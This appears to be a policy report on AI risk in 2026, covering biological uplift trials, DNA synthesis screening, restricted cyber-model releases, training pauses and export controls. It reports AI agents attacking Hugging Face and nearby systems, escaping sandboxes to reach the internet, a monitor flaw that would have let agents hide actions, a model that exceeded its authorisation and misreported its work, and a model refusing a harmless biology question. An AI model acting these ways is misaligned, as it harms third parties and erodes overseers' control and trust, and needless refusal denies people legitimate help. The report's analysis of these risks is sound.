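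AISI could test how much human defenders help by running Zero Energy again with a security team trying to stop the model, and then giving that team the same model to use. If the attacks mostly failed, the December result would be a warning mainly for organisations without such a team, but if they still mostly succeeded, even banks that follow the NCSC's advice would have reason to worry.

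## How much AI adds to biological threats

A single attacker who releases an infectious pathogen can endanger a whole system, because infected people infect others and one release can grow into an epidemic. A cyberattack usually has to reach many organisations, through shared software or repeated attempts, to endanger a whole system.

Defence also takes longer. A software company can write a patch in days and send it to every customer at once, but to protect people from a disease, scientists have to develop a vaccine or drug, test it, manufacture it in large quantities and get it to people one at a time. The COVID-19 vaccines were quick by historical standards, yet about 11 months passed between the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020 and the start of public vaccination in Britain that December.

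Biology favours the defender in one respect. A criminal can try an exploit on thousands of networks overnight, but someone growing a pathogen may wait days for an experiment to fail and still not know why. Each attempt's chance of success therefore matters more than in cybersecurity.

### Novices and trained experts

Successful biological attacks are extremely rare, and people who want to commit one seldom have the skill and resources, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. AI could change this by giving unskilled people some of the skill they lack, or by letting skilled people do more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned of both.

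The benefit of AI probably varies with a person's expertise in biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts in the relevant field are more likely to gain speed, breadth and help with failed experiments than basic abilities they lacked.

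A model that helps novices a lot could add less danger than one that helps experts a little. In an invented example, 1,000 untrained people each attempt an attack with a one-in-a-million chance of success. A model that makes each of them ten times as likely to succeed raises the expected number of successes from 0.001 to 0.01. If ten trained people each have a one-in-a-hundred chance, a model that doubles their chances raises the expected number from 0.1 to 0.2. The result depends on the starting numbers, and would be different if there were far more novices or if their chances were better to begin with.

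Trained teams can also use specialised models that most novices would not know how to operate. *Silicon meets DNA*, in the Hindustan Times, describes how researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used such models to design complete genomes, 16 of which became working viruses that infect only bacteria. These models can be fairly small, so a legal threshold based on training compute may miss them.

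### The Hong trial

The best evidence on novices comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025, they randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off.

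Most participants were undergraduates. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory, where staff trained them in safety and in using chatbots but taught them no biology. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that is not known to cause disease. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from.

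Hong and colleagues had decided in advance to judge the trial by how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Chance could easily account for that difference (P = 0.759), and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

So few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a sizeable effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. They calculate that at the rate they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

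The partial results were more favourable to AI, with the AI group doing better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in keeping cells alive and growing, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it. That difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner and got further through the intermediate steps of the others.

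After seeing the main result, Hong and colleagues decided to pool all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value of 1 means no effect, so AI may have made no difference or even lowered the chance of success, though the estimated probability that it helped at least a little was 85.5 percent. This is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance, but the upper limit of the interval still makes a very large benefit unlikely for these models and users.

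The trial provides almost no evidence about experts, because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. It was also easier than a real project, since participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous piece of work, yet most of them still failed.

The trial provides a baseline for newer models rather than a forecast of what they can do, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as the worst that a frontier model could do. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the best experimental evidence available in December 2026 concerns models more than a year old.

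### Bad advice and missing skill

Some people took the result to mean that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill acquired only through practice. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, which suggests that novices needed to see the work done. But researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the research organisation RAND found another cause when they reviewed the participants' conversations with the models (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*).

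They looked closely at a part of one task that needed no manual skill, in which participants had to choose the right components from a list. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested several components and then used the wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 people's final attempts followed a plan that could have worked. Twelve people finished the task. That is 21 percent of the 56, which made it look as though poor technique had stopped the other 44, but 41 percent of the 29 with a workable plan.

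The 29 may have been more careful or more able than the rest, so better advice would probably not have brought everyone up to 41 percent. Bad advice still seems to have been a substantial obstacle, and better models can remove it. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. This makes a larger effect in a new trial more likely, but it does not show how large the effect would be, because a person who gets correct advice can still ruin the experiment.

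### High test scores and failed experiments

Models do much better on written tests than the trial suggests. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test covers how to solve practical problems in a virology laboratory. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the test's developers left out explicitly hazardous material.

Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts averaged 22 percent on the portions of the test they took. Recent models working alone scored 55 to 61 percent, about as well as teams of top virologists, while novices using models scored only 28 percent. The novices may have had older models, which would explain some of the gap, but they also had to decide what to ask and which answer to believe.

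The 28 percent comes from a February 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues at the AI company Scale AI and elsewhere. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. This is well above the upper limit of 2.62 in the laboratory trial. The first figure measures accuracy and the second measures completed tasks, but the contrast suggests that models help more with work that a novice can do entirely on a screen.

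Comparisons with experts can also overstate what the models can do. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on biology tasks that they can largely complete by writing code. The paper acknowledges that an expert would more naturally do some of this work with a ready-made design tool, and that its experts varied widely in motivation and programming ability. Beating them shows that an agent can write the code, but not that it would be more useful than an expert in a laboratory.

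Older studies of written planning found that AI had little effect. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a RAND experiment in which 15 teams planned a biological attack on paper, some with models from summer 2023 and some without. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability. The experiment is weak evidence about current systems because it had few teams and used early models.

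*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a more recent test of laboratory judgement, gave models the records of 20 real research projects up to a point where the scientists had to decide what to do next. The best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the criteria for a good decision. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although their answers after a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The criteria were based on what each laboratory decided, which may not have been the only sensible choice. The test comes from Gamow Labs, a company that works in this field.

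A model can score well on written tests and still fail to help novices in a laboratory trial, because a written question describes the problem in an expert's words and asks for one answer. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one by hand. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* adds that real laboratory data include failed experiments and ambiguous images, which tests built from published figures may leave out.

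In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera points out that someone with a 50 percent chance of completing each of seven necessary steps has less than a 1 percent chance of completing them all. Raising the chance at one step to 90 percent increases the overall chance to only about 1.4 percent. Olvera concludes that an unskilled person would almost certainly fail even with AI's help on some steps.

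This argument is persuasive if AI helps with only a few steps. If it made every step 1.42 times as likely to succeed, as in the pooled estimate from the laboratory trial, each step's chance of success would rise from 50 to 71 percent, and the chance of completing all seven would rise nearly twelvefold, to 9 percent. At the bottom of the estimate's interval, 0.74, the chance of completing all seven would fall by almost nine-tenths. Because modest uncertainty about one task becomes very large when compounded over a whole project, we can conclude little from the trial about the danger of an actual attack.

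### Anthropic's and OpenAI's findings

Developers report their own conclusions in the system cards they publish with new models. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known weapons, but not CB-2, the threshold for help with novel ones. It calls the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thinks that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help attackers who already have substantial resources.

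Anthropic reached a milder conclusion about the less capable Claude Sonnet 5. It considers the model's help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons "limited", with some uncertainty.

The CB-2 question is mostly about experts, and there is less experimental evidence on them than on novices. According to MCNAIR, a group that reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asks whether a model could replace expert researchers or speed them up considerably. MCNAIR encourages Anthropic to run more tests with people, develop new tests with outsiders and commission independent assessments. This advice seems reasonable, since a computer test can measure how well a model designs a molecule but not how much time it would save a skilled team.

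A report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) finds that scientists use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory (Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*). This evidence from ordinary research is indirect, but a malicious expert would presumably face the same limits.

OpenAI told reporters in June 2025 that it expected its coming models to reach its high-risk class for biology, according to Fortune (2025). Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards that year because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. That is a weaker claim than saying the models had been shown to help, and much of the disagreement about biological risk concerns this difference.

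### Classifying a model as a precaution

Under a precautionary classification, a developer treats a model as if it had crossed a danger threshold because tests cannot rule that out. For example, in 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave the kind of help described in its threshold, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards that the threshold required (Anthropic's *System card* (2025)).

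One argument for precaution is that trials take a long time. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. A company that waited for such a trial before adding safeguards would have left the model unprotected for most of its useful life.

Leaving out safeguards could also cost far more than adding them. If safeguards cost $50 million, and leaving them out carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of contributing to a $1 trillion epidemic, the expected loss is $1 billion, or 20 times the cost of the safeguards. But nobody knows whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a million. At one in a million, the expected loss is $1 million, or one-fiftieth of the cost of the safeguards.

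Almost no result seems able to count against the classification. A high test score supports it, while a low score may only mean that the testers did not draw out the model's full abilities. A failed laboratory trial concerns models that are already out of date. The absence of attacks proves little, because it could mean that models give little help, that the safeguards work, or that hardly anyone wants to try. Transformer concedes that warnings of catastrophe rest on limited evidence and that informed people still disagree about how worried to be.

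The objection has merit, but it goes too far if it depends on reading the classification as a scientific claim. A developer that adds safeguards is taking a precaution before it knows whether the model is dangerous. It can also reach a firmer decision later. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the model that became GPT-6 Astra. Within a month it had concluded that the model did meet the threshold, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

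That case ended with a finding of danger, so it does not show that a developer would withdraw a precaution. Companies could answer the objection better by announcing beforehand what evidence would change their minds. For example, a developer might promise to relax some safeguards if a large enough trial with its current model put the upper limit of the benefit to novices below a stated figure. Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2 shows that a developer will sometimes decide a model is below a threshold despite considerable doubt.

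Biosecurity precautions sometimes hinder legitimate researchers. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a harmless question about preparing patients' samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused it on biosecurity grounds, while the slightly older Opus 5 and several open-weight models answered. An expert in the subject scored the two best answers, both from open-weight models, at 85 percent. The test used one question and one examiner, and a model that answers a harmless question would not necessarily help with a weapon. But a filter achieves very little by turning away a hospital scientist who can get the answer elsewhere for a few cents.

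### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Some defences work no matter which AI model an attacker uses, and the most developed of these is gene-synthesis screening. Many laboratories order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers, and suppliers that screen compare each order with known pathogens and toxins. If part of an order matches, the supplier investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

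For years, screening DNA orders was voluntary in most places. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who runs a company that makes DNA, explains that screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it may win the business. He also warns that AI can redesign a dangerous sequence so that it works the same way but no longer resembles anything in the screening database. Wider screening would therefore not be enough unless the screening also improved.

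The United States first regulated screening through federal funding. A framework of April 2024 required federally funded life scientists to buy synthetic nucleic acids from suppliers that screen orders, but in May 2025 the president directed officials to revise or replace it (ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes it as a workable system with real penalties.

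Under the new policy, recipients of federal funding may buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units that make up DNA), verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software. Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory may run only jobs that approved software has authorised. Offenders can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

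It does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals without federal funding, which is a serious gap because an attacker is unlikely to seek that funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the journal Science, describes other gaps that critics found. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries about people who divide an order among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rules apply only in the United States and only to newly made machines, and that scientists can alter existing DNA without ordering any. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomes the change from voluntary to verified screening but doubts that NIST will have enough money for the work.

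Congress could extend screening to every customer. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026, S. 3741, would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen both orders and buyers (Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*), and the House has its own version. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in a letter supporting mandatory screening, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The request therefore came from the manufacturers that would bear the cost as well as from AI developers, which have an interest in a rule that other companies would have to carry out. Congress had passed neither bill when NTI wrote about them on 12 November.

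Other governments, including those of Britain, the EU and New Zealand, are working on similar rules. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want to sell in the United States.

Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder that also helped pay for the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). At 80 percent, someone who tried three suppliers at random would still have a 49 percent chance (1 − 0.8³) of finding at least one that didn't screen. Sentinel Bio therefore wants to keep would-be attackers from learning which suppliers are lax. Attackers who don't know may try careful suppliers first, and if those suppliers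 report the orders they refuse, each report could bring the buyer to the attention of the police.

Screening can make an attack harder, but it doesn't help people already infected. Gronvall calls screening one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. These would also be useful in a natural outbreak, so a government has reason to fund them even if AI adds very little to the danger.

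## Why companies hold back or stage releases before harm occurs

A developer can postpone a release in a day, while vaccines and screening laws take months or years. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both withheld models or limited who could use them, mostly because of what the models did in tests rather than because criminals had already used them. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The harm could be very large and hard to reverse.
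2. Most of it would fall on people other than the developer and its customers.
3. It could arrive faster than courts, regulators and other institutions can respond.
4. If defenders get a head start, they can use the time to reduce the harm.

Supporters conclude that a developer should act before anyone has proved that its model will cause harm. This conclusion depends on all four premises. If the harm were small or easy to undo, a company could release the model, watch what happened and correct its mistakes. If the harm fell mainly on the company and its customers, they could decide for themselves how much risk to take. If institutions were quick enough, the company could leave the problem to them. And if defenders could do nothing with the extra time, a delay would only postpone the harm.

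Opponents deny different premises. Supporters of liability reject the second premise because if courts make the developer pay, outsiders do not bear the loss and the company has its own reason to wait. Narayanan and Kapoor originally disputed the third because they expected AI to spread slowly enough for society to adapt, and they gave little weight to the fourth. They have since softened their position on cybersecurity. Critics of developers' motives question the first because much of the evidence for it comes from companies that sell the models. Financial authorities broadly accept all four but point out that a head start helps only defenders who have access.

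### A ten-week delay

Suppose a company has a model that is very good at finding software flaws, and withholding it costs $50 million a week in lost sales. If the company releases it immediately, there is a 2 percent chance that attackers will use it to cause a $100 billion loss. If defenders have the model to themselves for ten weeks first, the chance falls to 1 percent. The delay therefore reduces the expected loss from $2 billion to $1 billion and costs the company $500 million in sales.

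These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real percentages. The delay's expected benefit equals its cost if it cuts the chance of disaster by half a percentage point. Someone who thinks ten weeks of patching would cut that chance only from 2 to 1.9 percent, an expected gain of $100 million, should oppose the delay.

The company pays the whole $500 million, while most of the $1 billion goes to other people. Liability would close only part of that gap, because the company could not pay for a $100 billion loss.

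A rival might release an equally capable model after three weeks, with no restrictions. Attackers would then no longer need the first company's model. If defenders have secured 30 percent of the benefit by that point, the gain is $300 million, and waiting the full ten weeks would cost $500 million. Releasing on the same day as the rival would be better, because three weeks of waiting costs $150 million and leaves a net gain of $150 million. The possibility of a rival release is therefore a reason not to promise a ten-week delay, but it isn't a reason to release immediately.

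This assumes that defenders make steady progress. If they spend the first three weeks checking which flaws are real and get only 10 percent of the benefit, the gain is $100 million, so even the three-week delay loses money.

If both companies agree to wait ten weeks, defenders get the full benefit. Waiting may also cost each company less, because part of the $50 million was business that would have gone to the other. If each loses $20 million a week when both wait, together they lose $400 million for the same $1 billion gain. But either company could win customers by releasing early, so each needs a way to check that the other is keeping the agreement.

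### Calls for coordination

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training. Sam Altman called at the time for common safety standards across the industry, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. The title of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggests that Meta, a competitor, was not slowing down.

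Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that by November both OpenAI and Anthropic had said pacing development would make sense. Both had also promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, the news agency ANI reported. An agreement to pace development would need checking, and these evaluators could do that if they see enough. Zvi Mowshowitz described OpenAI's evaluators as only "somewhat embedded".

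Companies would also have to agree on what to delay and for whom. The World Economic Forum's *Anthropic's Mythos moment* notes that no global rules exist on who should have access to such models. An agreement among competitors not to sell a product may also break competition law, which gives them a reason to want governments involved.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic offered Mythos to selected partners through Project Glasswing, a programme that gave about 50 organisations access to the model so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company limited access because no company had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such a model. In June, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other developers would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release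 them without safeguards.

American Banker's *Global regulators weigh cybersecurity reality of Mythos* reports that the first partners included JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley, and that Goldman Sachs also had the model by mid-April. The first group included few power, water, healthcare or communications companies. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, partly to fill these gaps. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

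IBM was not a member, and its senior vice-president Rob Thomas objected that "security improves more often through scrutiny than through concealment". IBM had an obvious interest, but Jim Zemlin, who runs the Linux Foundation, raised a similar concern from inside the programme. He pointed out that the volunteers and small teams who maintain free software have never had the budgets of large security departments, and he wanted access spread more evenly.

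A small bank without access to Mythos can still benefit from it. If a software maker uses Mythos to find a flaw in a program the bank uses and issues a patch, the bank is safer once it installs the patch. But the bank gets no such help with software written only for it, and it has to install patches as quickly as the banks that knew they were coming.

### What Glasswing's partners fixed

By 22 May, partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic had separately searched more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers examined 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos had rated high or critical, and found that 90.6 percent were real and 62.4 percent were in fact high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 severe flaws to maintainers, who had patched only 75 (14 percent). Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write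 patches.

Companies could find and fix flaws faster in their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

In October Anthropic reported that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that its own search of open-source software had found 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of the total were high or critical. Anthropic thought the true number was at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. But Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) says that only 33 organisations had supplied figures. If these were the most active ones, multiplying their results would exaggerate the total. The same report counts more than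 9,300 patches, which would fix about 7 percent of the flaws if each patch fixed one.

The figures for open-source software are harder to reconcile. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger on 9 November, which listed 37,966 reported findings and marked 217 (0.6 percent) as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. Three weeks later, Anthropic was reporting 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and had confirmed 629 of the flaws (12 percent) as patched, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

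Much of the difference probably arises because the larger total seems to include many findings that no person has checked. Late record-keeping may explain some of the rest. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had already found in September that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws while its ledger listed 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical and the maintainers 51.3 percent. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about flaws, but anyone can repeat these counts from the public ledger.

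VulnCheck also credits Anthropic with finding 442 officially catalogued flaws and knows of attackers using only two of them. This could mean that defenders fixed the others in time, or that attackers would never have found or wanted them. To measure the benefit of the head start, researchers would need to know how many of the patched flaws attackers later discovered independently, and no one has published that figure.

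### Access in three tiers

Glasswing had no fixed end date. After six months, on 6 October, Anthropic merged it with another programme for security professionals and divided access into three tiers. The Defense tier is for tasks such as investigating incidents and analysing malicious software, and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply. The Red Team tier is open only to organisations, which may also attack systems with the owner's permission. The Specialized tier has the fewest restrictions and covers tests of systems such as those that run power grids and transfers between banks. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet applicants for this tier.

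Anthropic tested whether the access tiers made a difference by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated cyber operations, with five attempts at each (Help Net Security, *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, 2026). Without special access, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense access, they blocked 46 and the model completed the other four. With Red Team access, they blocked none and the model completed 34. The filters detected these operations as attacks, but the test doesn't show how well they would detect an attack disguised as ordinary programming.

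Finding flaws faster than maintainers can repair them also makes it harder to decide when to publish them. EconoTimes reports that from January 2027 Anthropic plans to wait 30 days, instead of the customary 90, before publishing high- and critical-severity flaws. The shorter wait is safer if attackers are likely to find the same flaws soon, but it puts more pressure on maintainers who had asked for extra time.

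### Daybreak and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI expanded its equivalent programme, Daybreak, on 10 August 2026 and offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model that refuses fewer security tasks. Many defenders had complained that frontier models refused legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI has also committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months. Community banks, local governments, operators of critical infrastructure and open-source maintainers can apply, which addresses some of Zemlin's concern. The $1 billion figure does not, however, measure how many flaws the recipients have repaired.

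OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra from 7 August, when it warned about the model's cyber capabilities, until 3 September. It wanted to guard against criminals using the model and against the model taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. It ended the delay once it judged its safeguards good enough for a model at the Critical level. A small group of testers got the most advanced cyber functions first, and other defenders were to get them later through Daybreak.

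OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance of getting at least one answer. This calculation is only illustrative, because real attempts are not independent and Astra has further filters behind its refusals, but it shows why a high refusal rate does not necessarily mean a low risk.

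OpenAI also tested whether a model would attack the surrounding computers instead of doing its assigned task, as OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face in July. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none. It also warned that the safeguards might interrupt users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

Limiting only a model's dangerous functions costs much less than withholding the whole model. Suppose the company in the ten-week example can sell its model for everything except advanced security work, and loses $5 million a week instead of $50 million. Even if a rival's release means that defenders secure only 30 percent of the benefit, the company gives up $50 million over the ten weeks for a benefit of $300 million. But attackers may get past the filters on those functions, a risk that withholding the whole model avoids.

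OpenAI has since applied this approach to a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The model is also at the Critical level, and OpenAI offered it to ordinary ChatGPT subscribers in November with stricter filters and more monitoring, according to InfoCity's Russian-language news report *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

### The training pauses of August and September 2026

Pausing training can protect outsiders from a developer's own AI agents, which may do harm before the developer has sold anything. Unlike a staged release, it doesn't give defenders a new tool.

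OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the first pause to the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that Astra might be at the Critical level. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

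OpenAI used the time to isolate its test environments and to monitor more of what its models did. According to Fortune (2026), the company learned of the Hugging Face attack only a week after it happened. Its new system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring increases the computing needed for the monitored work by about 20 percent, and it acknowledges "great cost and delays" from its stricter security.

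Despite these repairs, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet in September, about three weeks after the large run restarted. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, this time for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. KQED's headline, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, links the second pause to a different set of incidents, which OpenAI had disclosed at about the same time.

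Before restarting on 1 October, OpenAI cut off internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped and reached the live internet, and OpenAI then fixed the flaws. The clearest benefit to outsiders from either pause came from a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February without realising that it was dangerous, and had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

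The evidence that OpenAI's own systems are now secure is weaker. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several vulnerabilities during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its safeguards for released products, but the two organisations had not verified this by late October.

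### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. That version was never released, and GPT-6.2 Astra took its place on 17 November.

OpenAI's reason for holding the model back was closer to a product fault. It did not depend on a capability threshold, since OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, which had reached the Critical level. A customer who asks an agent to tidy one folder would probably call the model defective if it reorganised the whole computer. But the same tendency in thousands of copies could affect many organisations at once, so a company could have held the model back for either reason. No one has published a measure of how much harm the extra two months of waiting avoided. OpenAI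 could provide one by testing both versions in the same way on whether they stay within their instructions.

### Anthropic's change to its pause pledge

In February 2026, two months before it withheld Mythos, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Under its revised safety policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

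The ten-week example shows why a company might want this exception. If a rival is about to release an equally capable model, a long delay costs money and protects few people. But if every company follows the same rule, only the leader ever pauses, and only until the others catch up. Two equally advanced companies would both continue, even if both would prefer to stop. This was close to the situation in November, when Zvi Mowshowitz reported that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one index of general ability.

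Anthropic still took the expensive precaution of withholding Mythos, but the change shows that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise when competition makes it costly to keep, which is when other people most need to rely on it.

### Companies as judges of their own risks

In each of these cases, the company that would lose money by waiting also decided how long to wait. OpenAI set the Critical threshold, tested Astra against it and concluded that its own safeguards were sufficient. In August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which contains the threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had good reasons to revise it, since the Hugging Face attack had happened during testing and not after a release. But a company that can change its rules while applying them needs someone else to confirm that it has not just made them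 easier to meet.

Restricted access can also be good for business. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and rejected the common belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He complained that Anthropic had not published enough detail for others to check its claims. The programme also gave Anthropic ties to large banks and software companies, which might later become regular customers.

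The precautions are still useful when they benefit the company commercially, because a patch protects people whatever the motive behind it. Anthropic also gave up sales by not releasing Mythos widely. The commercial benefits matter more for interpreting what companies say. A company might call a delay a safety measure when the model is unfinished or too expensive to run, and outsiders would have trouble telling the difference. They could judge better if the company stated in advance what would end the delay and let an independent evaluator confirm that it had happened.

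## Why and how governments intervened in 2026

A government that doubts a company's judgement about its model can overrule the company. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so it shut both models down for everyone. The department lifted the last of its restrictions on 30 June. According to an analysis in National Law Review, the order was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

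Treating a model as a danger to a whole system changes which officials deal with it, how fast they can act and how much they have to prove. If a chatbot gives one user bad medical advice, a court looks for a defect and an injury, and may take years to decide. Officials can treat a model as a matter of national security if they think it could help a foreign state break into payment systems. In Washington, this brought in the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department, which controls many exports and can restrict a product by sending a letter. Under one of the rules it used in June, Commerce must find an unacceptable risk that the product will reach certain foreign military users, but it does not have to show a defect or an injury.

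Supervisors responsible for financial stability can likewise tell a bank to repair its systems before any customer loses money, because that bank's failure could hurt others. But they have no authority over the companies that train the models, so in 2026 they worked mostly through the banks.

### The Executive Order of 2 June

The US government's general policy was milder than its treatment of Anthropic. On 2 June, President Trump signed an Executive Order, which is an instruction to federal agencies. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), invites AI developers to cooperate but does not require them to.

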